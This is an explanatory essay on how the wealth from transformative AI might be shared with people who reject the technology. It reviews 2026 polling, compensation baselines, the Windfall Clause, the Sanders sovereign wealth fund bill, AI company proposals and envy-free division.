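# Distributing the gains from transformative AI among people who object to it

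## What are the gains from transformative AI, and who objects to them?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for example by doing most human work. No AI has done this yet, but if one does, its owners could become enormously rich. Economists have proposed many ways of spreading the wealth, from regular cash payments to shares in companies. They mostly have in mind people who want a share and might not get one. Other people, for whatever reason, would rather the technology were not built or not used. It is much less clear what a fair division would give these objectors.

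There is no settled body of work on that question. Economists have tests for whether a division is fair and whether a change leaves anyone worse off. Philosophers have written a lot about consent, and governments have offered money to people who live near things they did not want. All of this was developed for other subjects, and some of it fits AI badly.

### What the gains would be

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the term for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more concrete version, which an AI can meet in any of three ways:

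- It could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology of that importance.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- It could be a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that drives the transition by itself.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses a stricter definition, requiring machines that do every economically valuable task better than humans. The looser definition is enough here, and has the advantage of including surveillance and weapons, which could transform a society without most of its members gaining anything.

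The most obvious gain is profit. Growiec and colleagues explain why it would go to few people unless governments stepped in. Each person has only one brain, which limits how unequal income from work can become, but people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for ownership of public stock. Once machines can do all the essential work, Growiec and colleagues expect the share of income that goes to computing hardware and robots to approach 100%.

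Other gains would come in forms besides money. If machines do the work for less and firms still compete, prices fall. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider machine intelligence far beyond the human level, which is more than transformative AI requires. They expect it to bring better medicine, access to space and perhaps lives that ageing no longer limits. They cite an estimate that self-copying probes could eventually reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars, whose matter and energy nobody owns today.

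These gains would reach objectors in different ways. Anyone can receive a bank transfer, and someone who never uses AI still pays less for bread if AI runs the mill. But a new drug doesn't help a person who refuses to take it.

The gains could be very large. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy in which 5% of world output would pay every person $40,000 a year and provide excellent healthcare. World output would have to be 50 to 75 times what it was in 2017, or about six doublings. An economy that large could easily afford to be generous, and to compensate anyone whom money can compensate.

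### Why people object

Of the reasons for objecting, fear of catastrophe has drawn the most attention in 2026. Bostrom and colleagues point out that everybody would bear this risk, whether or not they took part in the project or agreed to it. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still share the danger. People who object for this reason may have nothing against AI itself, and might drop the objection if someone showed that the machines were safe.

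Better engineering does much less to address religious or moral objections. A believer may hold that humans have no right to make minds. A secular philosopher may think it wrong to build a mind in order to make it work for us. On that view, making the machine perfectly obedient would make the wrong worse.

Another objection concerns work. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, pictures driverless trucks running on the interstate around the clock and worries about losing his job. A payment could replace his wages, but it is less clear that it could replace the standing that comes with being good at something other people need.

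Writers and artists often object to how AI is built, because developers train their models on other people's text and images, frequently without asking. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 people who research AI, build it, campaign about it or supply data for it, and one of the types they describe is the "reluctant data contributor". They take consent to require that a person knows what is happening and is free to refuse, and they doubt that a website's terms of service can achieve either. They also note that moderators on the discussion site Reddit closed more than 8,000 forums to the public in protest at the company's data deals with AI firms. Such an objector might be content with a licence and a fee, at least for future work.

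Some objections are local. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that people who oppose a nearby data centre mainly cite electricity costs, water use and noise. A few of them may not mind the same building farther away. Other people dislike the whole society that AI would bring. One respondent in the Los Angeles Times story thinks AI is wonderful for some purposes but expects people to overuse it, grow lazy and lose touch with one another.

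Many people hold several of these views at once. In October 2026, Ipsos polled US adults about the risks of AI for ABC News and the Washington Post. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Figures for religious objectors and artists are harder to find.

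### Three things a person can reject

People who say they are "against AI" may mean that they do not want it to exist, do not want to use it, or do not want money that comes from it. A person can hold one of these objections without the others, as some imaginary cases show.

| Accepts that AI exists? | Uses it? | Takes the money? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | A translator would abolish AI tomorrow, but clients expect her to use it and she cashes the cheque. |
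| No | No | Yes | A carpenter keeps AI out of his workshop and regards a payment as the least anyone owes him. |
| No | Yes | No | A novelist has to use AI in her day job, but refuses a payout because it would look like permission to train on her books. |
| No | No | No | A monk believes that building such machines is a grave wrong and that the money would make him party to it. |
| Yes | No | Yes | A farmer in a traditional community does without AI, has no quarrel with those who use it, and would welcome a dividend. |
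| Yes | No | No | Her stricter neighbour only wants to be left alone. |

A person can turn down money without anyone's help. Declining to use AI is harder, because an employer or a tax office may require people to use it, but a society could protect that choice. The first four people in the table want to live in a world without AI, which no government could grant to them alone because everyone else would have to live without it too.

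### How many people object

There is plenty of evidence that people are uneasy about AI, but little that they reject it outright. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys from 2026, all with randomly recruited samples, and finds more negative than positive answers in each. In June, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. Of these, 52% said "more concerned than excited", 9% "more excited than concerned", and 37% "equally concerned and excited". The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 38% in late 2022 and 52% by the summer of 2023, and has hardly changed since (Pew Research Center, 2026).

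Poll answers about AI depend a good deal on the wording of the question. Birnbaum reports that 55% of the 1,397 adults Quinnipiac University telephoned in March expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Ipsos asked 2,545 adults in October about society and about themselves. The Pulse of NH reports that 57% called AI bad for society, while 50% called it good for them personally and 49% called it bad for them. So at least some people think AI helps them but hurts society, and paying them would not address that objection.

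Questions about extinction show the same sensitivity. In September Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser adds the 38% who were very concerned to the 35% who were somewhat concerned and gets 73%. That is more than double the 33% who told Ipsos that the risk was high, but people who are somewhat concerned about a risk may still be willing to take it.

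*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in a late September survey of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. But very few of the 2,051 adults surveyed by CBS News and YouGov the same month wanted to stop AI completely, partly because they hoped for medical discoveries and wanted to keep up with China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

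In mid-September, Public First surveyed over 2,000 people in each of six countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the US) for the news outlet Politico. Respondents could say that AI was already good enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that work on more powerful models should continue for the sake of the benefits. Across the six countries, 45% to 51% chose the pause and 31% to 40% chose to continue, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that in the American sample, 48% chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% did not know.

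This last question probably comes closest to measuring objection to transformative AI, because a person can be happy with today's chatbots while opposing more advanced future systems. But some who chose a pause may want the technology later, once it is safer. The share of people who object to transformative AI could therefore lie anywhere between "very few" and about half.

Unease about AI does not keep people from using it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of US adults who had never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. Among adults under 30, 47% think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier, and Gallup (2026) notes that this generation has become more negative about AI while adopting it. People who don't use AI are not necessarily hostile to it either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local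 data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) reports on a mid-2026 survey of 1,320 adults. Of those who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to be bad for the country and nearly half did not, while 29% of frequent users expected it to be bad.

### Worse off than what?

To say that AI makes someone worse off, we need a baseline to measure their gain or loss against. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, each by their own judgement. Few large changes meet this standard, so economists also use a compensation test, which checks whether the winners could pay the losers enough to leave them no worse off or, in a stricter version, whether they actually do. A person's willingness to accept is the smallest payment for which they would agree to a change they dislike, though some people would not agree for any sum.

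Suppose AI arrives quickly and a truck driver loses their job to driverless trucks. The government taxes a shareholder in an AI company to pay the driver a yearly sum, which leaves the driver with $50,000 a year and the shareholder with $300,000. These figures are invented and adjusted for changes in prices.

| Baseline | Driver would have had | Shareholder would have had | Who loses? |
|---|---|---|---|
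| No AI | $60,000 | $150,000 | The driver, by $10,000 |
| Slower AI, no sharing | $45,000 | $220,000 | Nobody |
| Equally fast AI, no sharing | $20,000 | $330,000 | The shareholder, by $30,000 |

With slower AI, the driver keeps the job for some more years and then loses it, which lowers the yearly average. The outcome is the same in all three rows, but the loser is the driver in the first, nobody in the second, and the shareholder in the third. Compared with a world without AI, the arrangement passes the weak compensation test, because the shareholder has gained $150,000 and could easily give the driver another $10,000. It fails the strict test until the shareholder pays that money.

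The table counts only income. If the driver loved the work, $10,000 would not be enough, and if he believes AI may kill his children, he may refuse any amount. He would then be worse off in the second row too, so that row would no longer describe a Pareto improvement.

A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's share than their own. This test of fairness needs no baseline because it compares people with one another. If the two shares consist only of money, this division fails the test, because the driver would prefer $300,000 to $50,000.

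Researchers use different baselines. Growiec and colleagues compare redistributive policies with a world that has AI and no policy, which is sensible if the question is which policy reduces inequality most. But against that baseline, almost any transfer makes the driver a winner, and his objection to the trucks isn't counted. Bostrom and colleagues argue that fairness entitles the girl in Azerbaijan to some of the benefits, implicitly comparing her with a girl whom nobody has put at risk. The baseline in which AI develops more slowly is closest to what most Americans tell pollsters they want.

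A world without AI is a difficult baseline to use, though it may look like the natural one to an objector. No single country can bring it about while others keep building, and people in it would still age and die. Bostrom and colleagues note that for some people now alive, survival might depend on how soon the technology comes, so even the slower path could be fatal for them. Which comparison is right depends on what people were entitled to in the first place, and forecasting cannot settle that. Someone who thinks the driver had a right to a say before anyone built the trucks will start from the first row, while someone who thinks the shareholder had every right to build them and keep the proceeds will start from the last.

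## What do current proposals for sharing AI wealth offer someone who rejects AI?

The main proposals for sharing AI wealth were designed for workers who lose their jobs and citizens who own no shares. Objectors would get the same as everyone else, but they would have different concerns about it. A farmer who does without AI will want to know whether she has to use it to receive anything. Someone who is trying to slow AI down will ask whether the payment depends on AI companies growing, since her success would then reduce it. Many objectors will want some say over what the companies do. A monk who thinks the whole enterprise is wrong will want to know whether he can refuse his share, and whether refusing would end his part in it.

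### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, meaning yearly profits above about 1% of everything the world produces. No company has ever earned that much. Signing would be voluntary, but the promise would bind any company that signed. Because it would cost a company almost nothing unless it became enormously profitable, O'Keefe and colleagues think American law would let directors sign, even though directors must act in their company's interests.

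The payments would rise in steps, as income tax does, with each rate applying only to the profits within its step. A company just short of a windfall would pay a token sum. Substantial payments would begin when profits reached around 1% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion at the current output of roughly $120 trillion a year. At an illustrative rate of 25% on everything above that threshold, a company that made $3.6 trillion would pay $600 billion, or a little over $70 for each person alive.

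Under a windfall clause, a separate body would distribute the money. O'Keefe and colleagues leave its design open, but they want it to spend effectively, resist improper influence, and be both politically legitimate and acceptable to AI companies. It could pay people who never use AI, including people abroad. Taxes mostly help citizens of the country that collects them, so the girl in Azerbaijan whom Bostrom and colleagues describe would probably get nothing from an American tax. She might get something from a windfall clause, but she would still have no say over AI.

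One of the clause's aims is to compensate people who lose their work through no fault of their own. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that voters of all parties are more willing to support such people than to support people who choose not to work. This distinction could cause trouble for some objectors. A translator who loses her clients because machines are cheaper is clearly not at fault, but if she loses them because she refuses to use the machines, an official may decide that she chose to be unemployed. She could answer that nobody asked her before changing what her job required. A payment to everyone would avoid the argument, because nobody would have to prove why they were out of work.

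### From cash to kill switches

Most other proposals do pay everyone, and differ in what they pay. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank them by how much control they give people over capital, meaning the machines, companies and other assets that produce income. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly whatever a person can, and Trammell and Ho count robots as part of it. From least control to most, their ranking runs:

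- **Philanthropy.** The owners of the robots give money away because they choose to. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this.
- **Universal basic income.** The government pays everyone cash. People can influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them.
- **Sovereign wealth funds.** The state owns shares and passes on the returns. It can vote as a shareholder, and it keeps its dividends if a company moves abroad.
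- **Universal basic capital.** People own the shares themselves, so they can vote and collect dividends without going through the state.
- **Universal basic capital with kill switches.** People also get devices with which they can direct, shut down or even destroy some of the equipment they own.

The order isn't strict. Trammell and Ho note that citizens might have more influence through a democratic government that used its votes aggressively than as millions of small shareholders acting separately. Basic capital could also consist of non-voting shares.

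The usual argument for control is that it would make people's payments more secure. Workers can strike, and Trammell and Ho suggest that this may be part of why democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution. If robots do all the work, strikes lose their force, and a government could stop the payments with little to fear. Kill switches would restore the threat by letting people turn off machines as they once withheld their labour. Trammell and Ho also offer a counterargument: rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour earns little, and this support need not end.

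Trammell and Ho do not discuss people who object to AI, but control would give many objectors a chance to change how AI is used, which cash would not. A basic income would compensate a truck driver, but the driverless trucks would still be on the road. With enough votes in the companies that run those trucks, drivers could keep some routes for human drivers or insist on a slower change. People who fear a catastrophe could use their votes to demand more safety testing.

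Trammell and Ho point out that people could use a basic income to buy control, either through voting shares or, if they wanted something more tangible, a family farm. The farm might suit the carpenter very well. The voting shares are less promising, because one person's votes will almost never change a company's decision. An objector might sensibly spend the money on food and hope that other objectors bought the shares, but if they all reasoned this way, none of them would. Trammell and Ho also say that spreading control widely may benefit society as a whole, which is a reason for the state to hand out control directly.

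Kill switches are the only item on the list that would let one person reduce the amount of AI in the world without winning a vote. If a tenth of the population objected, received a tenth of the machines and turned them all off, they would lose the income, and everyone else could build replacements. The objectors would also still be exposed to any dangerous system that somebody else owned. Trammell and Ho concede that building destruction mechanisms into important infrastructure would itself carry immense risks, and they offer the idea mainly to show how far control could go.

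### The Sanders bill

The largest concrete plan is a bill that US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18, 2026, to put half of the stock of the country's big AI companies into a sovereign wealth fund. Thomson Reuters reports that Sanders chose to tax the companies' stock because he considers it far more valuable than their profits. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the one-time tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. A company with other businesses would have to split off the AI part, so that the public received shares only in that. Younger companies would pay when they grew large enough.

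Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current prices. It would pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion. If all of that were paid in cash to roughly 340 million people, each would get about $1,030 a year, or $86 a month, but the bill would also allow the government to spend the money on health care, education and housing.

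Most people would welcome this money, but it would be a poor substitute for a job. According to the British magazine Prospect, US workers earned almost $12 trillion in total in 2024, about 34 times the dividend. The truck driver in the earlier example was $10,000 a year worse off than in a world without AI. The fund would have to be worth about $68 trillion to pay everyone that much. Since it would own half of each company, the companies' combined value would have to grow from about $14 trillion to $136 trillion. An objector could therefore come close to full compensation for lost income only if the industry became almost ten times as large.

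It is also unclear where the cash would come from. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, have had trouble turning a profit, according to Prospect, although Anthropic reported one for the second quarter of 2026. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would probably have to sell shares, and the public would gradually give up its control. Selling 5% of its holdings every year would reduce the fund's stake from 50% to about 30% after ten years and 18% after twenty. The payments would also shrink unless the remaining shares rose in value by a little over 5% a year.

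That control is the most unusual part of the bill. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares, and Sanders says the public "must have the ability to slow it down". The president would nominate members from a list drawn up by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could hold more than four seats. One member would represent labour, and others would bring expertise in AI safety or represent privacy and public safety. Half of a company's votes is enough to block any measure that needs a shareholder majority, but not to pass one alone.

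An objector would influence all this only indirectly, as one voter among many. If about half of the public wants a pause, as the Politico poll suggests, a sympathetic president and Senate could appoint commissioners who would try to bring one about. Smaller groups would be much less likely to get what they want. The commission has no seat for people who reject AI on religious grounds, and its duty to promote financial solvency would make it hard to deliberately shrink the companies.

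Anyone could presumably just leave the cheque uncashed. But the fund would still hold shares on behalf of the whole public, including the monk, and he couldn't stop being a part-owner without leaving the country. He could also hardly avoid every school or hospital that the dividend had helped to build.

### Owning a stake in something you oppose

This is one reason some people who want to restrain AI have doubts about the bill. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* calls it a good start but warns that the public would own a "profitable, but toxic, asset". The companies' success depends partly on unpopular data centres, job losses and heavy electricity use, and taxpayers would have a financial interest in all three. For example, someone living beside a noisy data centre would receive a little more money each time the company built another.

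A government that owns AI shares also has a reason to regulate AI companies lightly. Norway has put its oil revenue into a fund now worth over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. Prospect notes that the country is greener than most in some respects, yet still issues licences for oil and gas projects in the Arctic. The magazine suspects that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, may see giving the public shares as a cheap way to guard against regulation. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar complaint about the US government's existing investments, comparing the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams.

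If a new safety law reduced the value of AI shares by a fifth, each person's yearly payment under the Sanders bill would fall by about $200. Somebody who thinks AI might kill her children would support the law anyway, but somebody who was only a little uneasy might hesitate, particularly if money for the local hospital depended on the shares too. Governments already have some interest in the industry's success because they tax AI companies. But taxes on profits arrive year by year, while a share price falls as soon as investors expect lower profits, so politicians would see the cost of a safety law at once.

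A government with half of the votes in an AI company would have a powerful way to slow AI down if it wanted to. With 5%, it would have almost no power over the company and would still lose money when the shares fell. For an objector, a small gift of shares may be worse than none, because it pays little and could make regulation less likely.

A share in a company can give its holder control without income. In 2025, the US government acquired a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto some of the company's decisions. A similar share in an AI company could suit an objector who wants to stop certain projects and doesn't want to profit from the rest. None of the plans for sharing AI wealth described here includes one.

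### What the AI companies propose

In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper that proposed a "Public Wealth Fund". Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* reports that the fund would give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in the growth that AI brings. The Next Web (2026) reports that AI companies would donate their shares, so the government would not have to buy them. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

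By July, OpenAI was talking to the Trump administration about a 5% stake in the company, though Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. The shares might go into "Trump accounts", investment accounts that the government opens for children. OpenAI hoped that other AI companies would give up similar stakes. If every company covered by the Sanders bill donated 5% of its stock and the fund paid out 5% of its value a year, each American would receive about $100. That is a tenth of what the Sanders bill would pay, and it would come with very little power over the companies.

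In June, Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework that groups its proposals by how badly AI damages the job market. Even with unemployment at about 5%, the company wants every American to have a capital account, starting with young adults and workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI. Governments could put shares in AI companies into these accounts, and owners could withdraw money for retraining, moving house or new qualifications. The accounts are a form of universal basic capital, and Anthropic admits that they would grow too slowly to make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

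A person could hold such an account without ever using AI. But an objector may not want to retrain for an economy she thinks should not exist, and the framework does not mention withdrawals for people who would rather live outside that economy. Some of Anthropic's other ideas could be harder on her. If unemployment reached about 10%, the company would offer monthly payments to displaced workers who had used up their unemployment benefit, and to new workers who could show they had searched for a job for some time. An objector who turned down every job that involved AI might struggle to prove she had really searched.

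In the same framework, Anthropic says that if jobs disappeared faster than the economy could adapt, it would support rules and incentives to manage the pace, as long as they applied to every company. Many objectors would value this more than an account, but such rules would start only after serious damage and would do nothing for people whose objections have nothing to do with jobs. For still worse unemployment, the company lists basic income and wealth funds among several possibilities but says it isn't ready to recommend any. Bloomberg Law reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested paying for a basic income by taxing AI companies or raising the tax on capital gains.

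In October, Anthropic also said it would put 5% of its stock into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders agreed, and that the stake would increase as the company grows. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that the fund might give to charities or pay "specific populations". Investors valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, so the stake could be worth about $50 billion, enough for a one-time payment of roughly $150 to each American.

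Of the plans so far, this one most resembles the Windfall Clause, because a company is offering to give away part of its wealth. It doesn't depend on profits on the scale of the world economy, but it has no fixed schedule of payments. Nobody yet knows who will receive the money. Brian Mittendorf, who teaches accounting at Ohio State University, told reporters that the announcement was more about future intentions than the company's current actions. The fund will be a limited-liability company, which has to disclose less than a charitable foundation and doesn't have to spend a minimum amount each year. Outsiders, including people who object to AI, will have no obvious way to influence it.

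### Buying shares, and sharing through low prices

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the Azerbaijan example, has argued for letting people worldwide invest in the companies that build advanced AI. This may soon become easier, because Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public and OpenAI plans to do so next year. Open investment is the easiest kind of sharing to refuse, since a person who does nothing never becomes an owner, but it gives nothing to people without savings. Shareholders may get votes, but a rich AI enthusiast can buy far more of them than a carpenter can. An objector who bought a few shares to vote against new data centres would almost certainly lose, and if the shares were newly issued, she would also be helping to finance the company.

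Companies could also share the gains by charging less. Suppose an AI service costs $100 a year per customer to provide and its owner, having few competitors, charges $300. Cutting the price to $100 would move $200 a year from the shareholders to each customer. Heavy users would gain most, and people who refuse to buy the service would gain nothing directly.

Non-users would gain indirectly if businesses passed on their savings from AI, as when a mill that uses it makes bread cheaper. How much they gained would depend on how much competition those businesses faced and how much of their spending went on things that AI makes cheaper. A carpenter who buys from other craftsmen would save less than a neighbour who shops at a supermarket. He would also have trouble refusing the benefit, since he would need to know which loaves were made with the help of AI and then find others.

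Low prices can also hurt objectors. The less a driving system costs, the more trucking companies will buy it, and the sooner truck drivers will lose their jobs. Drivers might be better off if the AI company kept its prices high and paid tax on its profits, provided the government passed some of the money on to them. Customers would prefer the lower price, so a company trying to benefit the public has to decide whether to favor the people who use its product or the people who lose their jobs to it. The second group is likely to contain more objectors.

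### Where the plans stood in December 2026

None of the public funds described above existed in early December 2026. The Sanders bill had not become law, although about seven in ten Americans favoured such a transfer of stock in a June survey that Schena (2026) cites. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the new Congress, but President Donald Trump could veto whatever it passed.

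Meanwhile, Sanders was also trying to stop the technology. In a Senate speech in early December, he called AI a national emergency. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he plans to revive a separate bill in January. The bill would make companies suspend work on advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements, and would permanently ban AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions. Many objectors would prefer this to any dividend. But if both bills became law, the ban would probably lower the value of AI shares and so reduce the $1,030 dividend.

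The Trump administration wanted a sovereign wealth fund too. The Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* reports that the White House found it would need Congress to create one, and began taking stakes in individual companies instead. It counts 41 such deals, of which 15 were complete in November and another four partly complete. Most of the money has gone into a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that when interviewers asked Trump in September about taking stakes in the leading AI companies, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company. Around the start of December Trump was reportedly considering a stake in Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI runs on, though he had said in late November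 that he was worried about the legal problems.

A stake held by a government department pays an objector nothing unless somebody sets up a way to distribute the proceeds. It gives her a say only if the government votes its shares as she would like, and Trump opposes regulating AI. Democrats in Congress say they want to investigate the existing stakes, which may make new ones harder to arrange.

The table sums up what each plan would offer an objector if somebody put it into practice.

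| Proposal | Pays people who never use AI? | Depends on AI companies growing? | Gives a say over AI? | Can a person refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Possibly | Yes, enormously | No | Cash yes, public projects hardly |
| Universal basic income | Yes | Depends on the tax that funds it | Only as a voter | Yes |
| Sanders bill | Yes, in the US | Yes | Indirectly, through the commission | The cash yes, the ownership no |
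| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Yes, citizens | Largely | Very little with a 5% stake | Probably the cash |
| Anthropic's capital accounts | Yes, in the US | Partly, if they hold AI shares | Only if the shares carry votes | Anthropic has not said |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Undecided | Yes | No | Undecided |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Yes | Partly | Yes, over one's own machines | Yes, or switch the machines off |
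| Open investment | Only those who buy shares | Yes | Votes in proportion to shares | Yes, by not buying |
| Low prices | Only indirectly | No, but AI use has to spread | No | The service yes, cheaper goods hardly |

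## What is an envy-free division when people can decline the technology?

Most plans for sharing AI wealth would give everyone the same thing. That works well when people want the same things, but a year of free AI services is worth nothing to a carpenter who won't use them. Economists devised the test of envy-freeness for groups whose members want different things. It suits objectors who only decline AI, meaning they wouldn't use it themselves but would tolerate others using it. The economists cited here were not writing about AI wealth, so this section extends their results, and its examples involving AI are invented.

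### The test

The economist Duncan Foley proposed the test in 1967. Everyone considers swapping places with each of the others in turn, and in Foley's words, which Velez (2016), in *Fairness and externalities*, quotes, "If no one is willing to change, the allocation is equitable." To put this formally, write xᵢ for the bundle of things that person i receives, and uᵢ for the value that person i places on any bundle. A division is envy-free if

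uᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(xⱼ) for every pair of people i and j.

Both sides of the inequality use the same person's valuation, so we only need to know whether a carpenter would rather have what a programmer has, not whether he enjoys his land more than she enjoys her AI assistant. If he multiplied all his valuations by ten, both sides would grow tenfold and the answer would stay the same. Thomson's survey *Fair Allocation Rules* (2007) presents Foley's test as the first criterion for dividing actual goods that needed only people's preferences and no measure of their happiness.

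The test for envy has nothing to do with the emotion, according to teaching notes from Pomona College. A monk may resent programmers, but he doesn't envy them in this sense if he wouldn't trade his bundle for any of theirs.

Throwing everything away would also leave nobody envious, so economists usually require efficiency as well, meaning that no Pareto improvement is possible. Hal Varian, who developed Foley's idea in 1974, called a division fair only if it was both envy-free and efficient.

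When there is only one thing to divide and everybody wants it, only an equal division is envy-free. The truck driver's and the shareholder's shares failed the test because they were unequal and consisted only of money. With two or more things to divide, people can get very different bundles and still not want to swap.

### Equal budgets and trade

The standard way to find such a division is to give everyone the same budget and let them buy what they like, at prices where supply equals demand. Nobody then envies anyone else, because each person could have afforded anyone else's bundle but chose their own.

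The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known picture of an envy-free division. Shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island decide to divide everything on it equally. Each gets the same number of tokens, and they bid for the island's resources until everything sells and nobody wants to run the auction again. According to the Pomona notes, Dworkin thought that nobody could say what an equal share was without a market, even though people often blame markets for inequality.

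Suppose 100 people own 100 units of AI services and 100 units of land in common. Eighty are users, who value a unit of AI at 3 and a unit of land at 1. The other 20 are objectors, who value AI at 0 and land at 1. If a unit of AI costs 3 and a unit of land costs 1, everything costs 400 in total, so each person gets a budget of 4. Each objector buys 4 units of land. Each user buys 1.25 units of AI for 3.75 and spends the remaining 0.25 on land. Together, the users buy all the AI and 20 units of land, and the objectors buy the other 80 units of land.

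| | A user | An objector |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an equal split, without trade | 4 | 1 |
| Value of own bundle after trade | 4 | 4 |
| Value they place on the other group's bundle | 4 | 0.25 |

This division is envy-free. A user would be just as happy with 4 units of land as with her own bundle, so she has no reason to swap. An objector would hate to swap, since he would lose almost all his land.

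Compared with an equal split, the objectors take the whole gain from trade, which is 3 for each of them and 60 in total. This is because the users end up holding both AI and land, so the two must trade at exactly the rate at which the users are willing to exchange them. The land the users give up is therefore worth as much to them as the AI they get from the objectors.

Objectors would do less well if there were more of them. Once there are more than 25, they want all of the land and bid against one another for it.

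| Objectors | Price of AI, in land | A user gets | An objector gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 1.25 AI and 0.25 land, worth 4 | 4 land, worth 4 |
| 50 | 1 | 2 AI, worth 6 | 2 land, worth 2 |
| 80 | 0.25 | 5 AI, worth 15 | 1.25 land, worth 1.25 |

In this example, an objector would get half as much land if half the population objected as they would if one person in five did. Half is about the highest share of objectors consistent with the polls.

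The objectors' share also depends on how much land there is. With 10 units of land instead of 100, the 20 objectors would buy all of it and get only half a unit each, even though the amount of AI is the same. Objectors who refuse anything made with AI could be in a similar position. They might receive large incomes but all want to spend them on the same few farms and handmade goods.

AI also has to be scarce. If companies could copy it at no cost, its price would fall to zero, the objectors would have nothing to sell, and they would be back to one unit of land each. *Fair Production and Allocation of an Excludable Nonrival Good* (Maniquet and Sprumont, 2004) studies fairness for goods that one person can use without leaving less for others, but that a supplier can withhold. AI software fits that description fairly well, though the chips and electricity that run it do not.

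### Are objectors owed anything for the AI they leave to others?

A division can be envy-free without equal budgets. In the case with 20 objectors, suppose all 100 people get one unit of land each and the users divide all the AI equally. A user's bundle is worth 4.75 and an objector's is worth 1. The objectors don't envy the users, who have the same amount of land plus something the objectors don't want. This division is also efficient. As long as the users share all the AI and the remaining land equally, each objector can get anything from 1 to 4 units of land without anyone envying anyone else.

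Freedom from envy therefore doesn't settle whether an objector should gain from AI at all. A user could argue that a person loses nothing when others take what she has no use for. The objector could reply that a hundredth of the AI was hers, and that she was entitled to sell it for whatever it would fetch. Equal budgets assume the objector's answer, because they treat AI as common property from the start. Thomson introduces them mainly as a convenient way to show that efficient, envy-free divisions exist, and notes that there are often other such divisions.

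### Dividing things that some people dislike

The objectors in the example place no value on AI, but a real objector might pay to keep it out of her house. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) covers such cases. "Manna" means whatever a group has to divide, and it is mixed if people like some of it and dislike some of it, or disagree about which is which. The paper assumes that doubling a bundle doubles its value to its owner, and that a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. It proves that a division based on equal budgets then always exists, and that this division is both efficient and envy-free.

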